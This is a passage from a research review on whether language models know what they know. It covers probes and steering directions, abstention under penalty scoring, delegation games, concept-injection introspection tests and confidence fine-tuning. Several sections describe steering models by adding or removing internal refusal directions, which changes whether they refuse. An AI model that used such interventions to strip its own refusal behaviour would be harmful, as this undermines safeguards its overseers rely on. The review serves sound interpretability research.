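Kazei tested whether Qwen3-1.7B uses two directions in its internal states by altering the states along each one. One direction separated upcoming refusals from wrong answers, and the other separated correct answers from the rest. Adding the refusal direction to the last prompt token, at 0.9 times the typical size of the state, made the model open with a refusal phrase on 97% of questions it had got wrong, up from 10%. Adding random vectors up to the size of the state had no such effect. Subtracting the refusal direction turned most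 refusals into wrong answers. Adding or subtracting the correctness direction changed few answers, and the effects were similar either way.

The refusal result shows control over how the reply begins more than control over whether the model judges that it doesn't know the answer. Only 30% of the steered replies ended as real refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with a refusal phrase, without changing its internal states, gave about the same rate. The correctness result is also limited, because a vector that is the same for every question cannot supply a missing fact, so the test could not have made the model correct on every question. The model might still use an estimate of correctness for something else, such as deciding how much to hedge.

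A probe's decoding accuracy was a poor guide to how much its direction influenced behavior. A probe trained on a slightly different version of the same state separated refusals from wrong answers equally well, but its direction had half the effect. A direction that Kazei optimised to produce refusal phrases worked at lower doses than either. Similarly, Kumaran and colleagues could read confidence in Gemma at some positions where steering had no effect.

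Several interventions can test whether a model uses the information a probe reads, provided they measure the model's words or choices. Luo and colleagues' blocks changed the probe's output, which showed where the probe's information came from but didn't test whether the model relied on it.

| Intervention | Result that suggests use | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Add a direction | Behavior shifts the predicted way, and the opposite way when subtracted | A random vector of the same size |
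| Remove a direction | Behavior that should depend on the signal gets worse | Removal of a random direction |
| Copy a state from one question to another | Behavior moves towards that of the source question | A copy between questions with similar signals |
| Block a connection | The signal's effect on behavior disappears | A block on other connections |

A negative result from removal is hard to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

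### Controls for a claim of latent knowledge

The necessary controls depend on the claim. A company that only wants to catch wrong answers can use a probe that reads the difficulty of questions, as long as it works on new ones. To support a claim that the model has knowledge about itself, the probe has to outperform the best alternative predictor, not just chance. Subhnil and colleagues set a minimum lead of 0.05 in AUROC before they evaluated their probes. Their main probe scored 0.81 at predicting wrong final answers, but a classifier using eleven features of the written solution scored 0.77 to 0.78, so the probe's lead fell short of that minimum.

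| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| A classifier given only the question | The probe recognises topics, dates or difficult wording |
| A classifier given only the written answer | The probe recognises fragments, length or format |
| A probe on another model's states, scored also where the two models' results differ | The probe reads difficulty that many models share |
| Arbitrary labels attached to recurring words or topics | The probe memorises associations from its labels |
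| Tests on whole topics and datasets left out of training | The probe learns a shortcut that works on one dataset |
| Layer and position chosen on separate questions | The best of many readings looks good by luck |
| A second training objective on the same states | The ranking comes from the choice of labels or training method |
| The same frozen probe after a change of prompt or a further turn | The signal follows the context or a retained answer, not correctness |
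| An intervention scored on the model's behavior, with a random change of equal size | The information is readable but the model does not use it |

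## Whether models act on the confidence they have

A probe or a written rating can be accurate without affecting anything else the model does. A stricter test is whether confidence affects a choice that should depend on it, such as whether to answer a question or pass.

The scoring that Ghosh and colleagues used, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass, sets up such a choice. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score from answering is

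$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-2) = 3p - 2$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is more than two thirds. Answering has an expected loss of 0.2 points at 60% confidence and an expected gain of 0.1 at 70%. Generally, a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points puts the threshold at $t$, so a threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 3 points and one of 90% needs 9.

To follow this rule, a model needs a confidence estimate that is lower for wrong answers than for right ones, a threshold that matches the stakes, and a policy that compares the two and acts on the result. A poor score alone doesn't show which of these is at fault.

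### Abstention in four phases

Some of the researchers who traced Gemma's ratings also tested whether confidence affects a model's choice to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

| Phase | The model's task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose one of four options | Measure confidence before abstaining is possible |
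| 2 | Choose an option or abstain | See whether Phase 1 confidence predicts abstention |
| 3 | The same, with steering (Gemma 3 27B only) | See whether changing confidence changes the choice |
| 4 | Abstain if confidence is below a stated threshold | See whether the choice follows the threshold |

The model's confidence was the softmax probability of its chosen option, rescaled with a single temperature fitted on other questions. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the Phase 1 questions right, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90.

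In Phase 2, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its Phase 1 confidence predicted these choices with a standardised effect of 0.99, about ten times that of the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence.

Confidence was the best predictor of whether GPT-4o abstained, but not a very good one. Its pseudo-R² was 0.106, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, and the fitted curve implies that GPT-4o still abstained about a third of the time at 90% confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers formed two bell curves of equal width, answering the same number of questions, starting with the most confident, would have given an accuracy of about 94%. The prompt may explain some of the shortfall, because it included a warning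 that some questions might have no correct option. Every question had one, but GPT-4o may have been judging the options as well as its own knowledge.

For Phase 3, the researchers built a steering vector much like the one for Gemma's ratings. This one contrasted correct answers that Gemma strongly preferred to abstaining with correct answers that it preferred only weakly. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

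Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real options, and 26.2% to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a choice. But their measure of the confidence shift includes the probability of the abstain option. Under greedy decoding, Gemma abstains exactly when that option is the most probable, so the measure is nearly the same as the outcome. The vector might therefore do little more than move a threshold. For tool use, Dong and colleagues could usually do that just as well by adding a constant to one word's logit.

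In Phase 4, GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not at the right points. With confidence $C$ and threshold both in percent, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

A model that followed the instruction would have $T_{50} = C$. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o abstained more than half the time once the threshold passed about 46%. The multiplier was 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek 671B and 0.66 for Gemma. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma hardly abstained until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%.

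Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after accounting for token probability, but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A signal can therefore be closely related to a model's choices without being a good guide to its errors.

### Bets, searches and challenges

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion after testing seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured each model's confidence in one conversation and compared it with what the model did in another.

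In the first setting, models bet up to $100 on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model should bet on an event if its own forecast is higher than the market's, and against it otherwise. In a warm-up with a fair coin, every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side. On the Metaculus questions, no model bet in line with its own forecast more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet against theirs.

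The betting prompt showed the market's probability, which could have changed the models' forecasts, but a model that moves its forecast only part of the way towards the market's should still bet on the same side. A better explanation may be that the models formed new forecasts, since they could reason before betting, while one of the confidence measures allowed only a single letter. Each model's bets had a correlation of about 90% between two versions of the task with different payoffs, so they followed something stable, which may have been a different forecast or a habit such as backing the favourite.

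In the second setting, models answered 400 trivia questions and could call a search tool if they were unsure. The prompt described the tool's answers as reliably correct. Pal and colleagues report that models often failed to call it even when their confidence was near zero. However, their measure for this setting is the rank correlation, across ten groups of questions, between confidence and the rate of answering without the tool. The correlation was mostly positive, but close to zero for Llama 3.1 8B with token-based confidence and for Mistral Small with stated confidence. It does not measure how often a model searches. For example, a model that searched on 2% of its least confident questions, and steadily less often on the others, would get the maximum score of 1.

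In the third setting, a user told the model its answer was wrong. A consistent model should keep its answer more often when it is confident. In the table, 1 means the rate of keeping an answer always rises with confidence, and −1 means the rate always falls.

| Model | Confidence from repeated sampling | Confidence from a true-or-false question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.585 | 0.039 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.573 | 0.761 |
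| Mistral Small | 0.684 | 0.421 |
| GPT-4o | not measured | 0.836 |
| GPT-4o mini | not measured | 0.879 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not measured | 0.436 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not measured | 0.563 |

The two columns describe the same behavior and differ only in how the researchers measured confidence. For Llama on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the score was 0.636 by one measure and −0.891 by the other. Pal and colleagues accept that perhaps none of their measures captures the belief a model acts on, if it has a fixed one. Calibration also predicted consistency only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.17, though this comes from only seven models.

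Kumaran and colleagues' finding that confidence influences a model's choices is compatible with Pal and colleagues' finding that it often does not determine them. For example, GPT-4o's confidence predicted well when it would give way to a user but was a poor predictor of its bets.

### Giving the model the probability

Neither study separates a poor estimate from a failure to apply a threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separates the two by telling models how likely their answers are to be right. Its main experiments used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

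Moon adapted a proposal by Kalai and colleagues in which a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $t$. The model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $t$. Subtracting $t$ from every score and dividing by $1-t$ gives the same penalties as the rule above. The table shows the models' average abstention rate on 500 questions.

| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
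|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With an added line asking for only an answer or "I abstain" | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line had a very large effect and the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less often when the threshold was higher. On up to 40% of questions, depending on the model, they declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a stricter one, which a model with fixed beliefs should not do.

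After recalibration, P(True) was above 50% for 46% of the questions, and the models' answers to those questions were right 71% of the time. The nearly constant rate with the added line could still be consistent with the rule if the models' confidence was below 50% for almost all their answers, but that confidence would be too low.

Moon then showed the models their own answers to 50 questions, along with a stated probability that each was correct and a threshold. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. When the prompt contained only the probability and threshold, the average was 0.182. Two of the four model families gave about as much weight to their own P(True) as to the stated probability, so the test does not fully remove the influence of their own estimates. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the stated probability, so it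 more likely failed at applying the threshold.

Some larger models did better on this test, including Qwen3-14B, which scored 0.46. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed Qwen3-14B's abstention rate on ordinary questions by only 3.4 percentage points. The ability to compare two given numbers was not enough for the model to apply a threshold to its own answers.

A program outside the model can compare the model's confidence with the threshold instead. At a threshold of 50%, a program that gave the model's answer only when recalibrated P(True) was high enough scored better than the prompt with the added line for all 12 models. The advantage was unclear at 75% and small at 90%. The recalibration needed labels from similar questions. When Moon fitted it on one trivia dataset and applied it to another with many obscure facts, the program did worse at 75% than abstaining every time.

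Training OLMo 3 to follow confidence thresholds of 50% and 90% did not teach it a general rule. It answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold unseen in training. At 75% it answered 1% of questions, but at least 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt.

### Errors that a push towards abstaining leaves in place

If a model's only fault were a low threshold for answering, making it more willing to abstain would remove many errors. Steering can test this without changing the weights. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three models towards "unknown" on 4,000 questions from PopQA. They compared each model's usual answer with five sampled ones. Among questions where none of the six answers was right, they called a wrong answer uncertain if it recurred in at most two samples and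 confident if it recurred in at least four. The table shows how much abstention rose, in percentage points.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |

A modest push toward abstaining turned many uncertain errors into abstentions but left most confident errors in place. A stronger push might prevent more confident errors, but it would also suppress more and more correct answers. Confident errors come mainly from a faulty confidence estimate, because the model handles them much like its correct answers.

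The effect of steering also depends on the choice of direction. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions of the form

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average hidden states of two groups, $\Sigma_W$ describes the variation within the groups, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives more weight to features that vary little within each group, which usually makes a better probe. A large $\lambda$ gives a direction close to the plain difference between the averages.

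They compared steering effects at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text. For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the plain difference did. The gap was smaller for "unknown", where the probe direction raised abstention on uncertain errors by 32, 28 and 18 points in the three models, close to the plain difference in two of them. A model may therefore still use the information a probe reads even when steering along the probe's direction fails.

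### Answering or handing over

*How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, an interim research report, introduced the Delegate Game, in which a model either answers a question or hands it to a teammate. The prompt first shows which practice questions the teammate got right. To maximize the team's score, the model should hand over a question whenever its own chance of being right is below the teammate's accuracy. That accuracy plays the same role as the two-thirds threshold.

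In the original version, a model succeeded if it was more accurate on the questions it kept than it had been on the whole set. Six of nine models succeeded on difficult multiple-choice science questions, typically gaining about 25 percentage points. The same models gained little or nothing on short factual questions.

Some choices followed misleading cues in the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to hand over questions whose answer was a person, although it did about as well on these as on others. When the analysis controlled for such cues, the model's earlier success on a question still predicted whether it kept that question, but only if the prompt included marks for its practice answers.

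The follow-up report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, notes that a model can have a useful estimate of whether it knows an answer and still gain no accuracy, because it hands too many or too few questions to its teammate. It therefore measures the correlation between each choice to answer or hand over and whether the model had previously answered that question correctly. Most models had a positive correlation on every set of questions, but the highest was 0.32. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash handed over too often, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash too rarely. The results were broadly similar when models could pass instead of handing over, so misjudging the teammate does not seem to explain the pattern.

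*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) extended the game to 17 models and controlled for features such as topic and question length. The correlation between a model's choices and its earlier correctness never exceeded 0.3. For the best model, the correlation between its choices and the entropy of its answer probabilities was nearly 0.5. The correlation with correctness was weak partly because these probabilities imperfectly predicted which answers were right.

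Some models rarely handed over questions even to a teammate that had answered every practice question correctly. With such a teammate, a model doesn't need to estimate its own accuracy, because handing over is always at least as good as answering. The failure must therefore come from the models' policy for delegating, and Ackerman suggests that post-training may have made some models reluctant to delegate.

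### Estimate, threshold or policy

Faults in the estimate, threshold and policy can all lead to the same wrong choice, but they respond differently to changes in the task.

| Fault | What points to it | Clearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Many errors remain among the most confident answers, wherever the cut-off is | Confident errors under steering towards "unknown" |
| Threshold | Choices follow confidence but switch at the wrong level | Models that hand over too many or too few questions |
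| Policy | Choices ignore the stakes when the prompt supplies the probability, or when no estimate is needed | OLMo 3 with stated probabilities, and models that keep questions from a perfect teammate |

GPT-4o's main fault in the abstention task seems to be its policy for deciding when to answer. A misplaced confidence threshold would have changed how many questions it answered, but it would still have answered the ones where it was most confident, and its accuracy on them would have been much higher than 69.1%. This assumes that its confidence estimates stayed about the same when abstaining became possible. However, its preferred option changed on 18% of the questions, so unstable estimates may be part of the problem.

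Gemma 3 27B's confidence was less informative, with an AUROC of only 0.62 on the same kind of question. Even a perfect policy for acting on it could not have avoided most of the model's errors without also declining many questions it would have got right. The small open models' estimates were good enough to be useful at a lenient threshold, but their policy for acting on them was poor.

Under the four claims about capability, models probably use confidence in these choices, since confidence predicts the choices and steering can shift them. This capability is not yet reliable, because a paraphrase or one added line can change the choice more than the stakes do. These studies predate or leave out the strongest models of 2026, which may be better at applying a threshold. Researchers could test this by varying the stakes on a fixed set of questions and comparing each model's choices with those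 made by a cut-off on its own confidence, set so that the same number of questions is answered. If the cut-off gave much better accuracy, the model would have a useful confidence estimate that it was failing to use when deciding whether to answer.

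## A signal present in the middle layers and denied in the answer

Self-knowledge can also concern a model's internal state, and in one respect this is easier to test than knowledge of whether an answer is right. Researchers can alter the state while leaving the text unchanged, then ask the model whether it notices anything. They know the true answer because they made the change, and the model cannot infer it from the wording of the question.

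In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models this way, using a method called concept injection. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey took the model's hidden state after a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average hidden state for other words. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half the trials. Lindsey then added the vector to the hidden states while the model answered whether it detected an injected thought.

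At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never reported one. Sometimes the vector influenced the reply but the model did not report it. After an injection of "ocean", for example, a model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

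In this design the vector stays active during the reply, so it can make the right word more likely even if the model has not detected the injection. Lindsey therefore counted a success only when the model reported an injection before naming the concept.

### Asking after the vector is gone

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed the vector before asking the question. They mainly used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. While it processed the first turn of a conversation, software added a concept vector at layers 21 to 42. The model stores a record of the tokens it has processed, and later tokens draw on this record through attention. The second turn, processed without the vector, asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message.

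The researchers supplied the opening words "The answer is" and read the probability of "yes" as the next token. The text was the same with and without an injection, so any difference had to come through the stored record. These are averages over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector:

| Prompt | P("yes") without injection | P("yes") with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.2% | 0.3% |
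| Question with an explanatory document | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The document explains how information from earlier tokens can reach later ones and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this help, "no" is still more likely than "yes" on average. Averaging the probability of "yes" on injected trials with the probability of "no" on the others gives an accuracy of 69.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

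The document made the answer depend much more on the injection, rather than only correcting a misplaced threshold. It raised the odds of "yes" about fourfold when there was no injection. If it had only added a constant to the margin between "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" with an injection would have risen from 0.3% to about 1.2%. The actual increase was much larger. The document was the same in both conditions, so it could not have revealed which trials had an injection. The unchanged weights can therefore use the stored trace to answer the question, but barely do so without the document.

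### Reading the answer before the last layer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if it were the final one. The difference between injected and uninjected trials appeared around layer 48, some layers after the last one where the vector was active. It peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%, then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. The paper describes this pattern as consistent across prompts. It calls the earlier part of this range the middle layers, but the peak is close to the end of the model.

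Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar pattern in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials where the model answered that it detected nothing, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its value without an injection. Later layers then reduced it. An injection lowered the ratio on unrelated questions whose answer was plainly no, so a general lean towards "yes" does not explain the rise.

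A thousandfold increase doesn't necessarily make "yes" the most likely answer, since it could raise the ratio from one in a million to one in a thousand. More importantly, the layers after an intermediate layer help decide the answer, so reading that layer as if it were final doesn't show an answer the model has settled on. The later layers may weigh a weak signal against other evidence as well as suppress it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not alter those layers to find out. They suggest that training on human feedback may discourage claims of self-awareness, that such claims may be rare in the original training text, or that an unfamiliar question may lead the model to a cautious "no". They tested none of these explanations directly.

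### The same weights under other prompts

The explanatory document had very different effects on other models, as these accuracy figures from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues show.

| Model | Question alone | With the explanatory document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

With the document, Llama answered "yes" 97% of the time when there was no injection. Its accuracy of 37.9% implies that an injection lowered this to about 73%, so the stored trace still affected the answer, but in the wrong direction. A poetic document about attention had a similar effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where an injection lowered the probability of "yes" from 47%. The weights retain a trace under these prompts too, but the prompt affects whether the trace makes "yes" more or less likely.

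Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reached its best accuracy, 84%, when Latin filler text preceded a vague question. The question asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and did not mention injected thoughts. Accuracy with the explanatory document was also 84% when the prompt falsely said that the researchers had fine-tuned the weights, compared with 69.6% when the prompt described the intervention correctly. The model can therefore detect the intervention without an accurate description of it.

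The vague question may also be easier because a model can answer it without detecting an intervention. If a trace of "love" remains active, the model can report that love is salient. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this possibility. The 84% figure is good evidence that the injected concept still influences the model, but weaker evidence that the model can report an intervention.

Other models were less sensitive to the exact wording of the prompt. Macar, Yang and colleagues tested seven prompts on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Three of the prompts, including one that told the model to be conservative because injections were rare, gave moderate detection with no false positives. But when the prompt did not mention injections and only asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, detection fell and false positives rose. Similarly, when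 Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 such a question, only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

### A lean towards yes

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked this with factual questions that had obvious answers, and the probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. This check is not very sensitive, because when a model is nearly certain, its margin can change a lot while the probability barely changes. Adding 3 to a margin of −10 raises the probability of "yes" from 0.005% to only 0.09%. Adding 3 when the probability starts at 0.8%, as it did with the explanatory document, raises it to 14%.

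The probability of "yes" did rise on questions where it had more room to change, by up to 25.8 points on confusing ones such as whether snakes have eyelids. This was more than the rise on the injection question under several prompts, but less than the 39.1-point rise with the explanatory document. Random vectors of the same size raised "yes" on the injection question by an average of only 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. The size of the disturbance alone therefore cannot explain the effect, but this doesn't rule out a bias towards "yes" that only concept vectors cause.

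*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by comparing margins. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest injection at the earliest layer raised the margin for "yes" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes correlated at 0.999. Detection accuracy had reached 97.3% after adjustment for the model's usual preference for "no", but that result came entirely from a general shift towards "yes".

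The same model did much better when asked which of ten sentences had received the injection. It was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, though only for injections in early layers. A bias towards answering "yes" cannot explain this result, so these weights let the model use information about the injection that the yes-or-no question does not elicit.

In a related test, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to choose the injected concept from a numbered list, shuffled between trials. At layer 62, the choices carried up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which of nine concepts was injected. The figure was 1.05 bits with the explanatory document and 0.61 with the question alone. With the document, the reading at layer 62 gave "programming" a probability of 99.7% when that was the right answer, but it also gave "programming" 43% on average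 across all nine injected concepts. It almost never identified "cats" or "bread".

A general lean towards "yes" could not produce this information about content. But the model might pick the number beside "programming" because that concept is still active, without recognizing that someone put it there. Lederman and Mahowald make this objection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept it.

### Where the default "no" comes from

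Macar and colleagues looked for the source of the denials in Gemma 3 27B. They used a tool that breaks each layer's activity into features, components that respond to particular kinds of input. Some features in later layers, which they call gates, promote "no" by default. An injection activates many weaker features in earlier layers, and these suppress the gates.

When the researchers set the top gates to their uninjected levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to their injected levels without an injection, Gemma falsely reported one on up to 25.1% of trials. Features that promoted "yes" had no comparable effect. Gemma's answers therefore use information about the injection, which a logit-lens reading alone cannot establish.

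Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors, then the same difference with its sign reversed. In 23.3% of pairs, both versions triggered detection. Detection therefore isn't just a push along one direction towards "yes", because reversing the vector would then have pushed towards "no".

Macar and colleagues also report that removing refusal directions, the internal directions associated with declining requests, raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. The starting detection rate was low because the injection was weak. At twice the strength, the unmodified model detected about 39% of injections.

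A change of threshold could explain this result, though it could not explain the effect of the document in Qwen. If the evidence on trials with and without an injection forms two bell curves of equal width, a threshold change that raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives to 7.3% would have started from about 0.1% false positives, which could easily appear as zero. On that assumption, the model with its original weights already separated the two kinds of trial about as well as the altered model did, but its threshold for answering "yes" was much higher.

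Training as an assistant seems to have developed much of Gemma's gate mechanism, and with it the ability to answer the question correctly, while refusal behavior made the model report fewer injections. The base version of Gemma reported an injection on about 40% of trials that had one and 42.3% of trials that did not, so it could not tell them apart. In OLMo, an open model family with public checkpoints from each stage of training, this ability appeared only after preference training.

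### Anomaly detection or self-knowledge

A model could detect an injection without knowing anything specific about its own state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, give the example of a program that prints a warning whenever the size of a hidden state exceeds some limit. It would detect large injections reliably, but it would have no representation of the state as its own. They argue that introspection in a strong sense requires such a representation and access to information that the input does not provide. Concept injection provides that information by design, but accurate reports do not show that the model represents the state as its own.

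The researchers tested whether models merely detect something unusual by adding trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had both passed the ordinary test, but they often reported these trials as injections. When the researchers added an answer option for manipulated text, Llama performed near chance and favoured the injection option, while Qwen favoured the answer that nothing had happened.

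Wrong guesses about the concept also suggest that the model detects a general disturbance. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, 74.8% of the wrong concepts named by Qwen3-235B were "apple", whatever the injected word. When the vector was stopped before the reply, the model mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in later layers, but how often it reported an injection hardly changed. Under one of the settings that worked best for detection, the injected model also claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time. It detected injections more often than this, but the result suggests that injections make the model more likely to report strange experiences in general. Lederman and Mahowald still call the detection introspection, of a kind that registers a disturbance without its content.

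A readable trace of the disturbance is even weaker evidence. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences and injected a vector four times the size of a typical hidden state into one of them. After a small part of the model's training, a probe located the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of base training, the model's answers were correct 89.6% of the time. But even before any training, with random weights, a probe located the sentence 37.2% of the time. A network with random weights has no self-knowledge to report, so we should expect some trace from the architecture alone.

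The model's own score also depended on the layer of the injection. Moving it from the first layer to the seventh reduced the trained model's accuracy from 89.6% to 37.7%, with the weights and the question unchanged. A failure with the injection at one layer is therefore poor evidence that the weights lack the ability.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply to Singh and colleagues that changing the text also changes the hidden states, so a model that confuses the two interventions may have access to its state but misjudge the source of the change. They claim only that Qwen's answers and hidden states carry information about whether there was an injection and which concept it involved, not that Qwen monitors its own states in the strong sense. They acknowledge that a general alarm together with a lingering trace of the concept could produce both results. The evidence supports a latent, usable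 capability to report an intervention, though not a reliable one. It would be useful to test whether the "yes" near layer 60 also appears when Qwen is given prompts like the ones about obsession.

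## Training a model to report its confidence: released or newly learned

Further training usually improves a model's confidence estimates more than a new prompt does. For example, *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model that writes its confidence as a number, such as "80%", by penalising it according to how far that number is from the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor et al., 2024) also argues for training. But training changes the weights, so its success doesn't show what the model could do before.

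If a little training produces a large gain that carries over to other subjects, this does not necessarily mean the training released an ability the weights already had. Labels add information from outside, and a model can learn which questions are hard without using information about its own state. Still, people commonly infer that the ability was already there, and the Codex appendix comes close to this view when it counts light fine-tuning as a way to reveal a latent capability.

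### What a small adapter can learn from labels

"A little training" often means LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains a small correction to it, called an adapter:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, so the adapter has 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as $W$.

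In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained one rank-16 adapter on 2,000 trivia questions with real confidence targets and another with the same targets shuffled among the questions. Both adapters fitted their training data about equally well, so even an adapter this small can memorise 2,000 arbitrary pairings. Only training on the real targets improved the model's confidence reports on new questions.

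That improvement on new questions can come from a rule about topics. Suppose a model gets 80% of geography questions right and 30% of medical ones, and training teaches it to write "80%" for every geography question and "30%" for every medical one. On a test with equal numbers of geography and medical questions, its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 0.75, but it has only learned to recognise the subject. A classifier with no access to the model could do that equally well.

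*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a method with labels of this kind. For each mathematics question, the training data contained one right and one wrong answer from the model, and the confidence label for both was an estimate of the model's accuracy on that question. The labels therefore had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the training data. After training, Qwen3-8B's confidence had an AUROC of 0.735. The labels could teach the model which questions were hard, but not which of two answers to the same question was right.

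Transfer to new subjects is better evidence of release, but it isn't decisive. *Rewarding Doubt* used reinforcement learning that penalised both over- and underconfidence, and takes the improvement on unseen tasks as a sign of "general confidence awareness". Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, also report gains in a range of untrained settings. But some signs of difficulty, such as obscure names or long calculations, recur across subjects, so a model could transfer by learning to recognise them in the question. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the question transfers less well.

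### Four predictions in Llama-3.1-8B

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) argues that training releases an ability the model already has. It hypothesizes that models have an internal structure that supports weak self-evaluation, and that later training connects this structure to their confidence reports and decisions.

The paper tests the hypothesis in Llama-3.1-8B with two tasks. In the Explicit Confidence Task, the model states its confidence, which the paper compares with the uncertainty in the model's probabilities for the answer options in a separate run. In the Delegate Game, the model either answers or defers.

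| Prediction | Result | Could new learning explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence tracks answer uncertainty before training on the task | The pre-trained model did better than chance, and instruction tuning and LoRA improved it further | Not the result before training |
| Training transfers between reports and actions | Training on the Delegate Game improved the Explicit Confidence Task | Yes, if both tasks share cues to difficulty |
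| Answer uncertainty becomes easier to decode from the states where the model reports confidence | It did | Yes |
| Altering the relevant directions affects self-evaluation | Confidence reports changed, while answer accuracy mostly stayed the same | Yes, if the altered weights are the trained ones |

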